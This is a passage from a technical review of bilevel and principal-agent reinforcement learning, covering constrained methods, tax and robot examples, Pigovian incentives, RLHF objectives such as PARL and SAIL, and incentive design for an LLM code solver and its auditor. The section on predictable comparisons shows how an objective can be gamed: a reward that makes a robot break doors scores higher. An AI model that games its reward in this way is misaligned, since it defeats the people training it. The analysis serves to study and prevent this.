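Agents often have constraints as well as rewards. A delivery robot, for example, may have to maximise deliveries while keeping its expected energy use within a budget. Under such constraints, the agent can have several best policies, and a small change in the reward or the budget can make it switch abruptly between them. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) therefore does not differentiate the best response. It fixes a training algorithm and defines the principal's objective as the average score of the policies that algorithm returns. This objective penalises rewards from which the agent learns badly, which the original formulation could not do.

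To obtain a gradient, they make the reward parameters affect only the probabilities of rewards, not their sizes. They replace each reward a, where |a| ≤ A, with a random reward that is 2A with probability ½ + a/(4A) and −2A otherwise. The average is still a. For example, suppose A = 2 and a fast trip is worth 1 to the driver. With no toll, the driver receives 4 with probability 0.625 and −4 with probability 0.375. With a toll of 1, each has probability 0.5.

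The toll now affects training only by changing the odds of these coin flips. For a fixed sequence of flips and other random events, training always produces the same policy. The principal can therefore apply the log-derivative trick, which is used to derive the policy gradient, to the whole training run. It subtracts the untrained policy's score from the final policy's score to reduce noise, multiplies the difference by the gradient of the log-probability of all the flips, and adds the direct effect of the parameters on the score. This method doesn't require an inverse Hessian or the derivative of any training step.

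The gradient estimate is very noisy because every reward in the training run adds a random term to it. Saxena and Aggarwal's method requires about δ⁻⁶ε⁻² interactions with the environment, where δ is the accuracy of the agent's training and ε bounds the principal's expected squared gradient. One factor of δ⁻² comes from the length of a training run, another from the objective's greater curvature, which forces smaller steps, and the third from the variance of the gradient estimate. If δ and ε are equal, the count is about ε⁻⁸, so halving both multiplies it by 256. They note that this count is not a lower bound and that removing any of the three factors would reduce it.

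A unique best response is no longer required, but other conditions are. For every choice of reward and constraint, some policy must satisfy the constraint with a fixed margin. The policy's Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly its parameters affect its choices, must also stay away from zero. For the driver this matrix is p(1 − p), so the policy class must exclude policies that choose either road with near certainty. Saxena and Aggarwal describe a class that meets their conditions, but a restricted class may not be able to represent the best policy, and longer training does not remove the resulting error.

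Their guarantee on the constraint is also limited because it bounds only the average amount by which trained policies exceed the budget. Runs that stay under the budget offset runs that go over. If half the runs exceeded the budget by 10 units and half stayed 10 units below it, the average excess would be zero. A principal who cares about safety would have to check the particular policy it plans to deploy.

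### Comparing the rates

In the table below, ε is always a tolerance for the gradient's squared length. Thoma and colleagues' comparison instead uses a tolerance for the length itself and gives HPGD's rate as the inverse fourth power of that tolerance. The two rates agree. For example, a squared length of 0.01 is a length of 0.1, and both formulas give 10,000 rounds if constants are 1.

PARL's 1/ε bound is on the number of reward updates with exact gradients, while HPGD's 1/ε² bound is on the number of updates that each use a single sampled gradient. Neither bound includes the agent's training between updates, and the computation per update can range from little to a great deal, so comparing the bounds doesn't show that PARL is faster. In the table, only the bounds by Gaur and colleagues and by Saxena and Aggarwal include the samples for both levels.

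The size of the gradient also depends on the units of U. If the city measures welfare in cents instead of euros, every squared gradient becomes 10,000 times larger, although the tolls and the drivers' behaviour are the same. A fixed ε is therefore meaningful only after the principal has chosen a scale. The methods also optimise different objectives, and the gradient of one can be small where the gradient of another is not.

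| Method | What the principal must know or observe | Second derivatives? | Unique best response? | What it converges to | Rate, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | The agent's reward, policy parameters and trajectories | Yes | Assumed | Stationary point of G | ε⁻¹ reward updates |
| M-SoBiRL (Yang and colleagues) | Rewards and transition probabilities | No | Yes, through entropy | Stationary point of G for a regularised agent | ε⁻¹ reward updates, with a fixed number of agent steps each |
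| SoBiRL (Yang and colleagues) | Reward gradients and a nearly optimal policy | No | Yes, through entropy | As for M-SoBiRL | ε⁻¹ reward updates with exact averages |
| Stoc-SoBiRL (Yang and colleagues) | Reward gradients and trajectories from any state and action | No | Yes, through entropy | As for M-SoBiRL | ε⁻¹·⁵ reward updates; ε⁻³·⁵ samples for the principal |
| HPGD (Thoma and colleagues) | Trajectories, κ, and how the parameters change rewards and transitions | No | Yes, through entropy | Stationary point of the average over contexts | ε⁻² reward updates |
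| PBRL (Shen and colleagues) | The agent's reward and a nearly optimal policy | No | Yes, through entropy, in the theorem | Stationary point of the penalised objective | λε⁻¹ reward updates |
| Two-policy penalty method (Gaur and colleagues, 2025) | Trajectories from two policies that it trains | No, but they must change smoothly | Treated as unique | Near-stationary point of G, up to network error | ε⁻³ samples for both levels |
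| Constrained method (Saxena and Aggarwal) | A full record of each training run | No | No | Stationary point for the chosen training algorithm | δ⁻⁶ε⁻² interactions for both levels |

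## Examples in robotics, navigation and taxation

The toll has one parameter, and a simple formula gives the driver's response. Chakraborty and colleagues describe three richer problems, in each of which the principal controls only a few numbers:

| Example | The principal controls | The agent wants | The principal wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | The position of a workbench | To bring components to the workbench without moving too fast | To use little energy |
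| Household | An income tax rate and a consumption tax rate for each good | Savings, goods and short working hours | Social welfare, including tax revenue |
| Maze | The position of the goal | To reach the goal | The agent's success, with the goal close to its original position |

The workshop paper gives formulas for the arm and the household, and the 2024 version adds the maze. The workshop paper's only simulation is a small grid world that resembles the maze.

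### A robot arm and its workbench

The arm's state s consists of an angle α and an angular velocity w. The agent chooses an angular acceleration a. At each step, the angle grows by w and the velocity by a. The agent's reward is

r = −λ₁‖s − ν‖² − λ₂w²,

where ν = (x, y) is the position of the workbench. The first term should draw the arm towards the workbench, and the second should keep it slow.

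However, the formula subtracts a position in a room from an angle and a velocity. Taken literally, x is a target angle and y is a target velocity. If y is 1 and the two weights are equal, the terms containing w favour a velocity of ½, so the agent has an incentive to swing the arm past the workbench instead of stopping there. Replacing s in the first term with the position of the arm's hand, which is (ℓ cos α, ℓ sin α) for an arm of length ℓ with one joint, would fix this.

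The principal's utility is U = −Σ aₕwₕ. Mechanical power is torque times angular velocity, and torque is proportional to acceleration, so the sum looks like a measure of energy use. But the product is negative whenever the arm brakes, so braking counts as energy recovered. Since wₕ₊₁ = wₕ + aₕ, each product equals ½(wₕ₊₁² − wₕ² − aₕ²). For an arm that starts and ends at rest, the velocity terms cancel over the whole movement, which leaves

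U = ½ Σ aₕ².

The principal therefore prefers larger accelerations and harder braking. If the arm stays still, U is 0. If it accelerates by 1 in one step and brakes by 1 in the next, it turns through an angle of 1 and U is 1. If it accelerates and brakes by 2, it turns through an angle of 2 and U is 4. A principal who followed this formula would move the workbench further away to make the arm accelerate and brake harder.

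One fix is to count the absolute value of each product as energy used, which assumes that braking recovers nothing. The two movements then use 1 and 4 units of energy, and the principal prefers a closer workbench. But the best place for the workbench is then wherever the arm already is. Chakraborty and colleagues set Z to zero in this example, so the principal has no reason to want the components carried anywhere. In a factory, the principal's objective would need a penalty for moving the workbench away from the next machine, or a limit on where the workbench can stand.

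### A household that pays taxes

The household owns assets s. In each period it works n hours at a wage w and spends cᵢ on each good i. The government sets an income tax rate x and a consumption tax rate yᵢ for each good. The household's assets become

s′ = s + (1 − x)wn − Σᵢ cᵢ,

and its utility in that period is

u = f(s) − γn² + Πᵢ ( cᵢ / (pᵢ(1 + yᵢ)) )^νᵢ.

The first term is the value of owning assets, the second is the burden of work, and the product is the benefit from goods, where pᵢ is the price of good i before tax. At a price of 1 and a tax rate of 25 percent, for example, spending 100 buys 80 units. The government maximises the total over time of

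v = g(s) + Σᵢ cᵢ/(1 + yᵢ) + ψ ln( Πᵢ cᵢyᵢ / Πᵢ(1 + yᵢ) + wxn ).

This adds together a value for the household's assets, the goods it buys, and the logarithm of tax revenue with a weight of ψ.

Some of the notation is ambiguous. The symbol γ stands for both the discount factor and the cost of labour so, taken literally, a more patient household also dislikes work more. The exponents νᵢ describe the household's tastes, but ν also stands for everything the government controls.

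The printed formula for tax revenue multiplies the revenue from each good instead of adding it. Suppose the household spends 125, tax included, on each of two goods, and both tax rates are 25 percent. Each good brings in 25, for a total of 50, but the formula gives 25 × 25 = 625. If the government removes the tax on one good, revenue should fall to 25, but the formula gives zero.

The income tax causes a deeper problem because it changes the household's assets, not its reward. The gradient of Chakraborty and colleagues has no term for changes in the transitions, and x does not appear in u, so the gradient omits the entire effect of income tax on the household's behaviour.

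A household that lives for two periods shows the effect. Suppose it works only in the first period, at a wage of 20, and enjoys its assets in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, an income tax rate of x and a disutility of n² from working n hours, it chooses n to maximise 0.9(1 − x)20n − n², so it works 9(1 − x) hours. Tax revenue is then 180x(1 − x), which peaks at 45 when the rate is 50 percent. A government that assumes fixed hours expects every rate increase to raise revenue, so it sets the rate at 100 percent, where the household stops working and revenue is zero.

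The 2024 gradient makes this mistake because it keeps only the direct effect of x on revenue. The 2023 gradient lacks even that term, so it would never change the income tax. Methods that let the principal change the transitions, such as HPGD, can avoid both errors.

The government's formula also leaves out the burden of work. If the household works ten hours instead of eight, it earns more and pays more tax, so v rises even if the household would rather have had the free time.

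### The maze and the grid-world experiment

In the maze, a robot on an N × N grid moves up, down, left or right towards a goal g. The principal can move the goal away from the far corner, but at a cost. It maximises

−λ₁‖g − (N − 1, N − 1)‖² + λ₂E[R_g(τ)],

where R_g(τ) is the robot's reward for reaching the goal. Chakraborty and colleagues call this example navigation with human feedback, but the formula contains no human judgement.

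In a 5 × 5 grid with no walls, a robot starts at (0,0) and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each move. The far corner is eight moves away, so the reward there is worth 4.30. With λ₂ set to 1, the principal leaves the goal in the corner if λ₁ is 1. If λ₁ is 0.3, the best position is (3,3), with a score of 4.71. If λ₁ is 0.1, the principal puts the goal at (0,0), so the robot doesn't need to move.

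With only 25 squares, the principal could try each one as the goal. A gradient method needs a version of the reward that changes smoothly as the goal moves between squares.

The experiment in the workshop paper has the same structure. The agent starts at (0,0), and its reward depends on how quickly it reaches a goal that the principal can move. The principal's score is the agent's reward minus λ times the distance between the goal and a fixed target. Chakraborty and colleagues ran the algorithm for about 50 reward updates with λ equal to 1, 10, 15 and 30. The goal stayed near the target when λ was high but moved towards the agent when λ was low, which gave the agent a higher reward.

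These results show that the software can trade one term against the other, but the formula determines the direction of the trade. Suppose the agent loses 20 for each unit of distance between its start and the goal. Moving the goal one unit straight towards the agent then gains the principal 20 but incurs a penalty of λ. Any working optimiser should find that the move is worthwhile if λ is 10 but not if λ is 30.

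The experiment also cannot show whether it helps to account for the agent's response, which is the method's main new idea. Apart from the agent's reward, the principal's score depends only on the goal, so both want the same behaviour. If both add up the agent's reward in the same way, the gradient term for the agent's response is zero. A principal who ignored that term and retrained the agent after every move of the goal would follow the same gradient.

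The 2023 gradient would give the wrong answer here. Its response term is zero and it has no direct-effect term, so only the cost of distance remains, and the goal should move to the target for every λ. The results reported for low weights must therefore come from either an extra term in the software or an agent that had not finished learning.

Chakraborty and colleagues say the experiment validates the algorithm's alignment performance. This claims too much, especially as they name no baseline and do not give the grid's size or the target's position. A better test would give the principal a goal that conflicts with the agent's, such as keeping the robot out of a particular corridor.

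### Steering an agent through four rooms

Thoma and colleagues tested such a conflict in a simulated grid of four connected rooms. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, which is one of two equally likely locations. One third of the time, it moves at random instead of in the direction it chose. The principal wants the agent to pass through a marked cell on the way. It can penalize the agent's actions in different cells, up to a total of 0.2, but this is meant to lower the principal's own objective by β times the penalties. The printed formula has the wrong sign for this term, because it subtracts the penalties, which are negative numbers, and so imposing them would raise the principal's objective.

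The second goal is easy for the principal because the shortest route already leads through the room with the marked cell. For the first goal, the principal has to penalize the shortest route enough that the agent takes a long detour. Suppose the short route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 30. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal is worth 0.90 by the short route and 0.74 by the detour, so the penalties on the short route must total about 0.16 before the agent switches. A penalty of 0.05 makes the principal worse off and has almost no effect on the agent, so a method that takes small steps can get stuck near zero penalty.

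Thoma and colleagues compared HPGD with two other methods. Adaptive Model Design (AMD), which they adapted from the 2022 work of Chen, Yang and colleagues, calculates the exact gradient from full knowledge of the MDP. The zeroth-order method needs only the principal's score, but has to query the agent's response twice for each gradient estimate. The table shows the principal's average score over ten random seeds for different values of β and the entropy weight κ:

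| κ | β | HPGD | AMD | Zeroth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.003 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.003 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.005 | 3 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

HPGD did much better in two of the nine settings. In the first row, it left the local optimum after about 5,000 steps and used the whole penalty budget to divert the agent from the short route. AMD used 38 percent of the budget and the zeroth-order method 26 percent, and neither diverted the agent when it was heading for the first goal.

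Thoma and colleagues attribute HPGD's escape to the noise in its gradient estimates. This noise helps in practice, but escape is not assured because the convergence theorem guarantees only a stationary point. HPGD's standard error in the first row is 0.088, which is large for ten seeds and suggests that some runs did not escape.

In the other seven settings, AMD scored higher than HPGD five times and equalled it twice. Thoma and colleagues say that they chose the setting in the first row to demonstrate the escape, and that the methods perform equally in most cases. Where HPGD scored lower, it stayed within about 11 percent of AMD, although it learned from sampled trajectories and AMD had the full model. This seems a more useful result than the two large wins, since a principal outside a simulation rarely has the full model.

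The agent is simulated, and the reported score is the objective the methods optimise. That is reasonable for this task because anyone can check whether the agent passes through the marked cell.

### Taxes for two kinds of household

Thoma and colleagues also simulated a tax problem much like the household example. Their formulas use a separate symbol for the cost of labour and add up the revenue from different goods correctly. Thoma and colleagues treat the income tax as a change to the transitions. Random noise in the household's assets makes the probability of each next state a smooth function of the tax rate, so the principal can differentiate it.

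The simulated economy has three goods, each with a price of 1, and two groups of households of equal size. The exponents describing their tastes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the first group and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for the second. The households learn how much to work and spend by deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The government can set each tax rate between 0 and 300 percent, although an income tax above 100 percent would make households lose money by working.

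HPGD increased social welfare by about 25 percent during the run. It raised the income tax quickly, which increased revenue. It also set a low tax on the second good, which the households like most on average, and a high tax on the third, which they like least. A footnote gives a final rate of 190 percent for the second good, which contradicts the text. That rate is probably for the third good, because the footnote is attached to the remark about that good.

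The zeroth-order method reached about the same welfare more slowly and did not set different tax rates for the three goods. Thoma and colleagues consider this a weakness, but the welfare formula gives little reason to tax the goods differently. A household with these tastes spends fixed shares of its budget on the three goods, whatever the tax rates. If its total spending and working hours stay the same, welfare depends only on the total consumption tax it pays.

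Suppose a household in the first group spends 100. A 100 percent tax on the third good alone and a tax of about 5.3 percent on all three goods would each raise 5 and leave the household with 95 units of goods. The government's formula gives both taxes the same score, but the household is worse off under the first, which reduces its own benefit from goods by 6.7 percent, compared with 5 percent under the second.

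The 25 percent gain is therefore in the score from the government's formula, and the households may have fared differently. The formula omits the burden of work, as does the version by Chakraborty and colleagues, and it credits the government with revenue that the households never get back. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. A rise from 100 to 125 is 25 percent, but adding 100 points to every score would make the same 25-point rise 12.5 percent.

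Reporting each group's utility before and after the tax change would show whether both groups gained or whether the revenue term accounted for most of the increase. Better optimisation can't settle the separate question of who decides what the formula should count.

### Pigovian taxes in games with several agents

A Pigovian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm they do to others. In the toll example, a toll of 2 would be Pigovian because each fast trip costs the residents 2. The same principle supports paying people whose actions benefit others.

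*LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies the principal-agent model to several agents that learn in the same environment. An additional tax agent acts as the principal and learns taxes and allowances that align each agent's reward with social welfare.

The method was tested in two games, Escape Room and Cleanup, which *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) had also used. In Escape Room, a certain number of players have to cooperate before others can leave. In Cleanup, apples grow more slowly as waste builds up. A player can clear the waste, but the others can then collect the apples without helping.

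A small version of Escape Room shows how the tax works. There are two players, and one must hold a lever for the other to leave. Leaving gives a reward of 10, and holding the lever gives a reward of −1. A player who considers only its own reward never holds the lever, so nobody leaves and both score 0. Holding the lever has an externality of 10, the other player's reward for leaving. An allowance of 10 raises the reward for holding the lever from −1 to 9, so one player holds it and the other leaves.

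An allowance of 2 would also have worked here. But if the allowance equals the full externality, like a toll equal to the harm, the tax agent doesn't need to know each player's costs. A player whose cost is 8 will still hold the lever, and one whose cost is 12 will not. Both choices are right because the other player's gain is between 8 and 12.

The tax agent still has to estimate the externality, which depends on what the other players do. If the second player also stays at the lever, nobody leaves and the first player's cooperation benefits no one. The right payment therefore changes as the players learn, so the tax agent has to keep adjusting it.

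It can also move rewards between players. If the player who leaves gives 5 to the one who holds the lever, they finish with 5 and 4 instead of 10 and −1, and the total stays at 9.

Hua and colleagues report that the method significantly improves social welfare over state-of-the-art baselines. In the preprint, *LOPT* (2023), the learning curves reach the optimum in Escape Room, and the Cleanup experiments use two agents. The baselines include ordinary policy gradient in Escape Room and standard actor-critic and proximal policy optimisation in Cleanup. Beating these three shows that the agents need some incentive to cooperate. Testing the Pigovian principle itself would require comparing payments equal to the externality with payments of other sizes.

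*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* has agents learn to reward each other, without a separate principal. In the small Escape Room example, the player who wants to leave gains by giving the other player a reward of any size between 1 and 10. The experiments covered Escape Room with two and three players, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and Cleanup on a 10 × 10 map, and the agents came close to the best individual results.

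Private payments of this kind may work less well in larger groups. If one agent's cleaning helps twenty others, each of them would prefer somebody else to pay for it. A tax agent can charge all twenty, but only if it has the power to tax them and can measure how much each one benefits. It can do both in these games because all the agents are simulated learners, and everyone who gains or loses is a player whose reward the simulation records.

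## Human preferences and language-model training

People who cannot write down the behaviour they want can often say which of two attempts they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main application in the 2024 version of PARL, fits a reward to such comparisons and trains the agent on that reward.

### A reward fitted to comparisons

The usual model of the choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If R_ν(τ) is the sum of the rewards r_ν along a trajectory, the probability that a person prefers τ₀ to τ₁ is

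P_ν(τ₀ ≻ τ₁) = exp R_ν(τ₀) / ( exp R_ν(τ₀) + exp R_ν(τ₁) ).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Totals of 3 and 1 give 88 percent, as do totals of 103 and 101, and equal totals give 50 percent.

Let c be 1 if the person prefers τ₀ and 0 if the person prefers τ₁. The principal's problem in PARL is then to

maximise E[ c log P_ν(τ₀ ≻ τ₁) + (1 − c) log P_ν(τ₁ ≻ τ₀) ] over ν,

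where both trajectories come from the agent's best response to r_ν. The principal's utility is the log-probability that the fitted reward gave to the choice the person actually made. It is close to 0 for a confident correct prediction, −0.69 for a coin toss, and far lower for a confident error.

The usual alternating procedure treats the preference pairs as fixed data each time it refits the reward, so it omits the response term that PARL includes. Shen and colleagues apply their penalty method to the same kind of problem.

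### The robot experiments

In 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues compared A-PARL with earlier methods on three simulated tasks. In Walker, a two-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling. In DoorOpen and ButtonPress, a robot arm has to open a door or press a button whose position varies.

A simulated teacher, rather than a person, compared the trajectories using the task's true reward. To make the teacher more like a person, the experimenters had it choose partly at random, make mistakes and give more weight to the end of a trajectory.

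The experiments compared A-PARL with two baselines. PEBBLE uses the alternating procedure, and PEBBLE+SURF also trains the reward on altered copies of the data and on unlabelled pairs, for which it predicts the labels. An "oracle" agent, trained directly on the true reward, provided a reference for attainable performance. Averaged over five random seeds, A-PARL earned more true reward than either baseline and approached the oracle's performance much sooner.

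Chakraborty and colleagues claim that their method needs up to 63 percent fewer samples to solve a task. In the text, they do not specify which task, baseline or level of reward this figure refers to. They also do not report how many comparisons each method used, which would matter most if real people had to make them.

To make the comparison with A-PARL fair, Chakraborty and colleagues limited SURF's altered copies and guessed labels, since SURF uses data that A-PARL does not. They say that more or better copies and labels could improve SURF significantly. The results are therefore better evidence of A-PARL's advantage over PEBBLE than of its advantage over SURF without those limits.

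After half a million steps, the robot arm trained with A-PARL opened the door, while the one trained with PEBBLE got stuck. The researchers present this as a check that the agent had not found a way to exploit errors in the fitted reward, but PEBBLE's arm may have got stuck because it had learned less.

The most useful missing experiment would be to run A-PARL with the response term switched off and everything else unchanged. Without it, some other difference between the programs could explain the gain. The software's first-order approximations add to this doubt. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) warn in *SAIL* that the approximations in the earlier robotics work can be arbitrarily bad.

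### When predictable comparisons reward bad behaviour

The PARL objective measures how well the principal can predict people's choices, not how much people like the agent's behaviour. Since the principal also influences which trajectories people compare, it can raise its score by making the comparisons easier.

In an invented example, a robot can open a door by turning the handle or ramming the door. Turning the handle always works and has a true reward of 1. Ramming is equally likely to open the door at once, with a true reward of 2, or break it, with a true reward of −2. Its expected true reward is therefore 0, so the robot should use the handle. People choose between any two results according to the Bradley-Terry model with these true rewards. The principal already has the correct rewards for both results of ramming and only has to set v, the reward for using the handle.

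Suppose the robot maximises its reward. If v is 1, it always uses the handle. Every comparison is between identical results, so the principal's score is −0.69. If the principal lowers v to −1, the robot always rams the door. Half the pairs are still identical, but the other half compare an open door with a broken one. People prefer the open door 98 percent of the time, so these pairs score −0.09 on average, and the overall score rises to −0.39. The wrong value of v doesn't lower the score, because nobody ever sees the robot use the handle.

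The same thing happens gradually if the robot's choices are partly random. With an entropy weight of 0.5:

| Reward for the handle, v | Share of attempts that ram the door | Average true reward | Principal's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true value) | 12% | 0.88 | −0.62 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | −0.49 |
| −1 | 88% | 0.12 | −0.44 |
| −2 | 98% | 0.02 | −0.41 |

A principal that starts with the right reward and follows the full gradient will move away from that reward. At v = 1 the direct effect is zero, because the true reward predicts people's choices best. The response term is about −0.11, so the principal lowers v. The principal's score keeps rising as the robot gets worse.

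The alternating procedure would leave v at 1. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the true reward is performatively stable but not performatively optimal. Here the performative optimum is the wrong target, and the harm comes entirely from the term that the alternating procedure ignores.

A-PARL's agents earned more true reward in the robot experiments, and this example does not show that the same thing happened there. The response term may even have helped by producing pairs that differed more, so that the principal learned more from comparing them. But once the principal has learned the reward from these comparisons, the robot does not have to keep breaking doors.

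### Regularisers and fixed evaluation sets

A regulariser weakens the incentive without removing it. Suppose the principal incurs a penalty of λ(v − 1)² for moving v away from its true value of 1. With λ = 0.1, the best v is about 0.3 and the robot rams the door on 35 percent of attempts. With λ = 1, the best v is 0.94 and the robot rams the door on 13 percent of attempts, close to the 12 percent under the true reward. But the principal must already know the true value to set this penalty. If it wrongly centres the λ = 1 penalty on 0, the robot rams the door on 52 percent of attempts.

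Regularising the robot instead makes it respond less to v. If its entropy weight is 5, the robot behaves almost at random. A principal that starts from the true reward then stops at a nearly correct reward, about v = 0.7, and the share of ramming rises only from 45 to 46 percent.

A fixed evaluation set removes the incentive. If the principal scores every reward on the same comparisons between the handle and ramming, the robot can no longer affect the data. The best score is then −0.39, at v = 1, and lowering v to −1 reduces it to −0.61.

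The set of comparisons has to cover whatever the agent might do. If the robot discovers that it can climb through a window, and no comparison includes this, the fitted reward for it may be far too high. A principal can deal with new behaviour by using a version of the alternating procedure that keeps the old comparisons, adds new ones and treats the whole set as fixed at each refit.

One could also subtract the part of the score that depends only on how divided people are. The true reward then scores 0, and no other reward can do better. However, a reward that makes the robot always ram the door also scores 0, because its error about the handle never shows. The principal no longer gains from choosing the bad reward but has no reason to avoid it either.

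A more direct objective would score the behaviour itself, for example by how often people prefer it to a fixed reference. If the reference is a robot that uses the door handle, another robot that uses the handle wins half the comparisons and one that rams the door wins 39 percent. A principal with this objective would want the response term, because the term would lead towards behaviour that people like.

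### One level instead of two

RLHF is now used mainly to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which developers train a model on demonstrations, fit a reward to comparisons of its responses, and then optimise the model for that reward while keeping it close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward and trains the model directly on the comparisons.

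Ding and colleagues use the idea behind DPO to reduce the two levels of PARL to one. They penalise the language model for moving away from its starting policy π₀, with weight β. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy π for a reward r then satisfies

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, and Z(x) is the same for every response to that prompt. Z cancels when the principal compares two responses, so the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. The principal chooses the policy directly and needs no Hessian.

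The gradient has two parts. One is the DPO gradient, which improves the prediction of people's choices for given responses. The other changes which responses the model produces, and favours pairs whose outcome the model predicts well. At the start of training, when π equals π₀, the model gives each response in a pair a one-half probability of being chosen, so the second part averages to zero and begins to affect training only as the model learns.

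Suppose, for example, that a model has two possible answers and starts out giving each half the time, that β is 0.5, and that people prefer the better answer in 88 percent of comparisons. DPO on a large fixed set of these comparisons would produce a model that gives the better answer 98 percent of the time. Ding and colleagues' objective is highest at only 79 percent, because a model that nearly always gives the better answer mostly produces pairs of equally good answers, and nobody can predict which of those a person will choose.

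Ding and colleagues report that SAIL outperforms earlier iterative methods with little extra computation. Their results do not contradict this example, because a practical run may stop well before reaching the optimum of its objective.

In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine the same objective. They can guarantee that it is strongly concave, and so satisfies the PL condition, only within a distance of about 0.174/β from the starting parameters. They therefore add a second KL penalty, with weight γ, that keeps the model near a reference policy. They prove that the PL condition then holds throughout a bounded set if γ is large enough. The proof covers models in which training changes only the last layer, and it assumes that changing the parameters in any direction affects the model's choices.

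The penalty makes the objective easier to optimise but does not correct what it measures. In the two-answer example, a γ of 0.1 with the starting model as reference reduces the share of better answers from 79 to 73 percent. But Wu and colleagues find that their version outperforms the original on robot and language tasks, possibly because the penalty makes training more stable.

*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses errors in the preference labels by optimising for the worst labels within a chosen range. The responses still come from the model being trained, so the incentive to make comparisons predictable remains. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the bilevel formulation and applies it to language models without using second derivatives. Its introduction also notes that the PL condition, which PARL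 assumes, fails for common kinds of policy.

### Who leads and who follows

Other recent work describes language-model training as a Stackelberg game, but the leader is not always the player that designs the reward. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), the language model is the leader and the reward model is the follower in STA-RLHF, a 2024 method. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), both players are language-model policies. The follower sees the leader's response before giving its own, and neither player sets a reward for the other.

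*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) is closer to the principal-agent model. The leader is a reward-model provider that wants to maximise the user's utility, and the follower is a language model. The provider can use a reward that differs from the user's true reward, because a model held close to its starting policy responds too weakly to the true one. Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 10 percent of the time, a good answer is worth 1 to the user and a bad one 0, and β is 1. The model then gives the good answer 23 percent of the time with the true reward, and 94 percent of the time if the provider raises the reward for a good answer to 5.

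Exaggerating the reward also magnifies mistakes. If the provider has misjudged which answer the user prefers, the larger reward makes the model give the wrong one 94 percent of the time. A bound on the reward limits how much training can change the model's answers, whether the provider is right or wrong.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains two language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce pairs of responses on which five preference models disagree, rather than looking for predictable comparisons. The language models share a score equal to four times the variance of the five predictions, so it is 0 when all five agree and 0.96 when three are certain of one answer and two of the other. Such pairs are a natural place to look for errors in a fitted reward. Bad responses do no harm here because the two language models are meant only to find hard cases.

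### Rewards for a solver and an auditor

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, give the principal two agents. A solver writes a Python program for a given task or abstains. An auditor reads the program and either writes a test that should expose a bug or abstains. The principal gives each result a value:

| Result | Value to the principal |
|---|---|
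| Correct program, no flag | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, flagged | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Response cut off at the length limit | 0 |
| Correct program, flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, no flag | −1.0 |

The agents do not receive these values as rewards. An outer controller chooses a reward profile r, which lists what each agent earns for each result, and looks for the profile that maximises

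Φ(r) = W(θ₁*(r), θ₂*(r)),

where W is the principal's average value and θ₁* and θ₂* are the solver's and auditor's parameters after they have adapted to r.

A simple model of the two agents shows why copying the principal's values may not work. Suppose the solver gains 0.5 from a bad answer but loses 2 if an audit exposes it. The solver is indifferent when the auditor checks 25 percent of answers. Doubling the penalty to 4 lowers this rate to 12.5 percent, so in equilibrium the auditor checks less often and the solver behaves no better than before.

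The solver's behaviour in equilibrium depends on the auditor's rewards instead. If the auditor gains 1 for a catch, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses a further 0.5 for a false alarm, the equilibrium share of good answers is (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.5), or 60 percent. Raising the reward for a catch to 4 increases the share to 87 percent. Agents that learn gradually may not settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues let the controller change the rewards during training.

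The controller chooses among eight profiles without a gradient, using Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly between options of unknown value. For each profile, it keeps an average of the principal's past results, giving recent ones more weight. It then draws a random score around each average, with a wider spread for profiles it has tried less, and uses the profile with the highest score.

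Both agents started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Training used 3,609 programming tasks over 80 rounds. In each round, the solver trained for 75 steps and then the auditor trained for 75, both under the chosen profile. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once and evaluated it on 200 other tasks, with eight attempts at each.

| Method | Wrong programs, as a share of all attempts |
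|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Both trained, simple correct-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Both trained, default profile throughout | 59.8% |
| Both trained, profiles chosen by Thompson sampling | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52 percent below the best baseline. Part of the reduction comes from abstaining, but the solver tended to abstain on tasks it would have failed. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer, it failed on 86 percent of the tasks it would have skipped, compared with 58 percent of all tasks.

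On 400 tasks from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the share of wrong programs was 56.75 percent, compared with 84 percent with the simple rewards. But the principal's value was lower than with the simple rewards, the solver trained alone, or the original model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver abstaining too often on these harder tasks.

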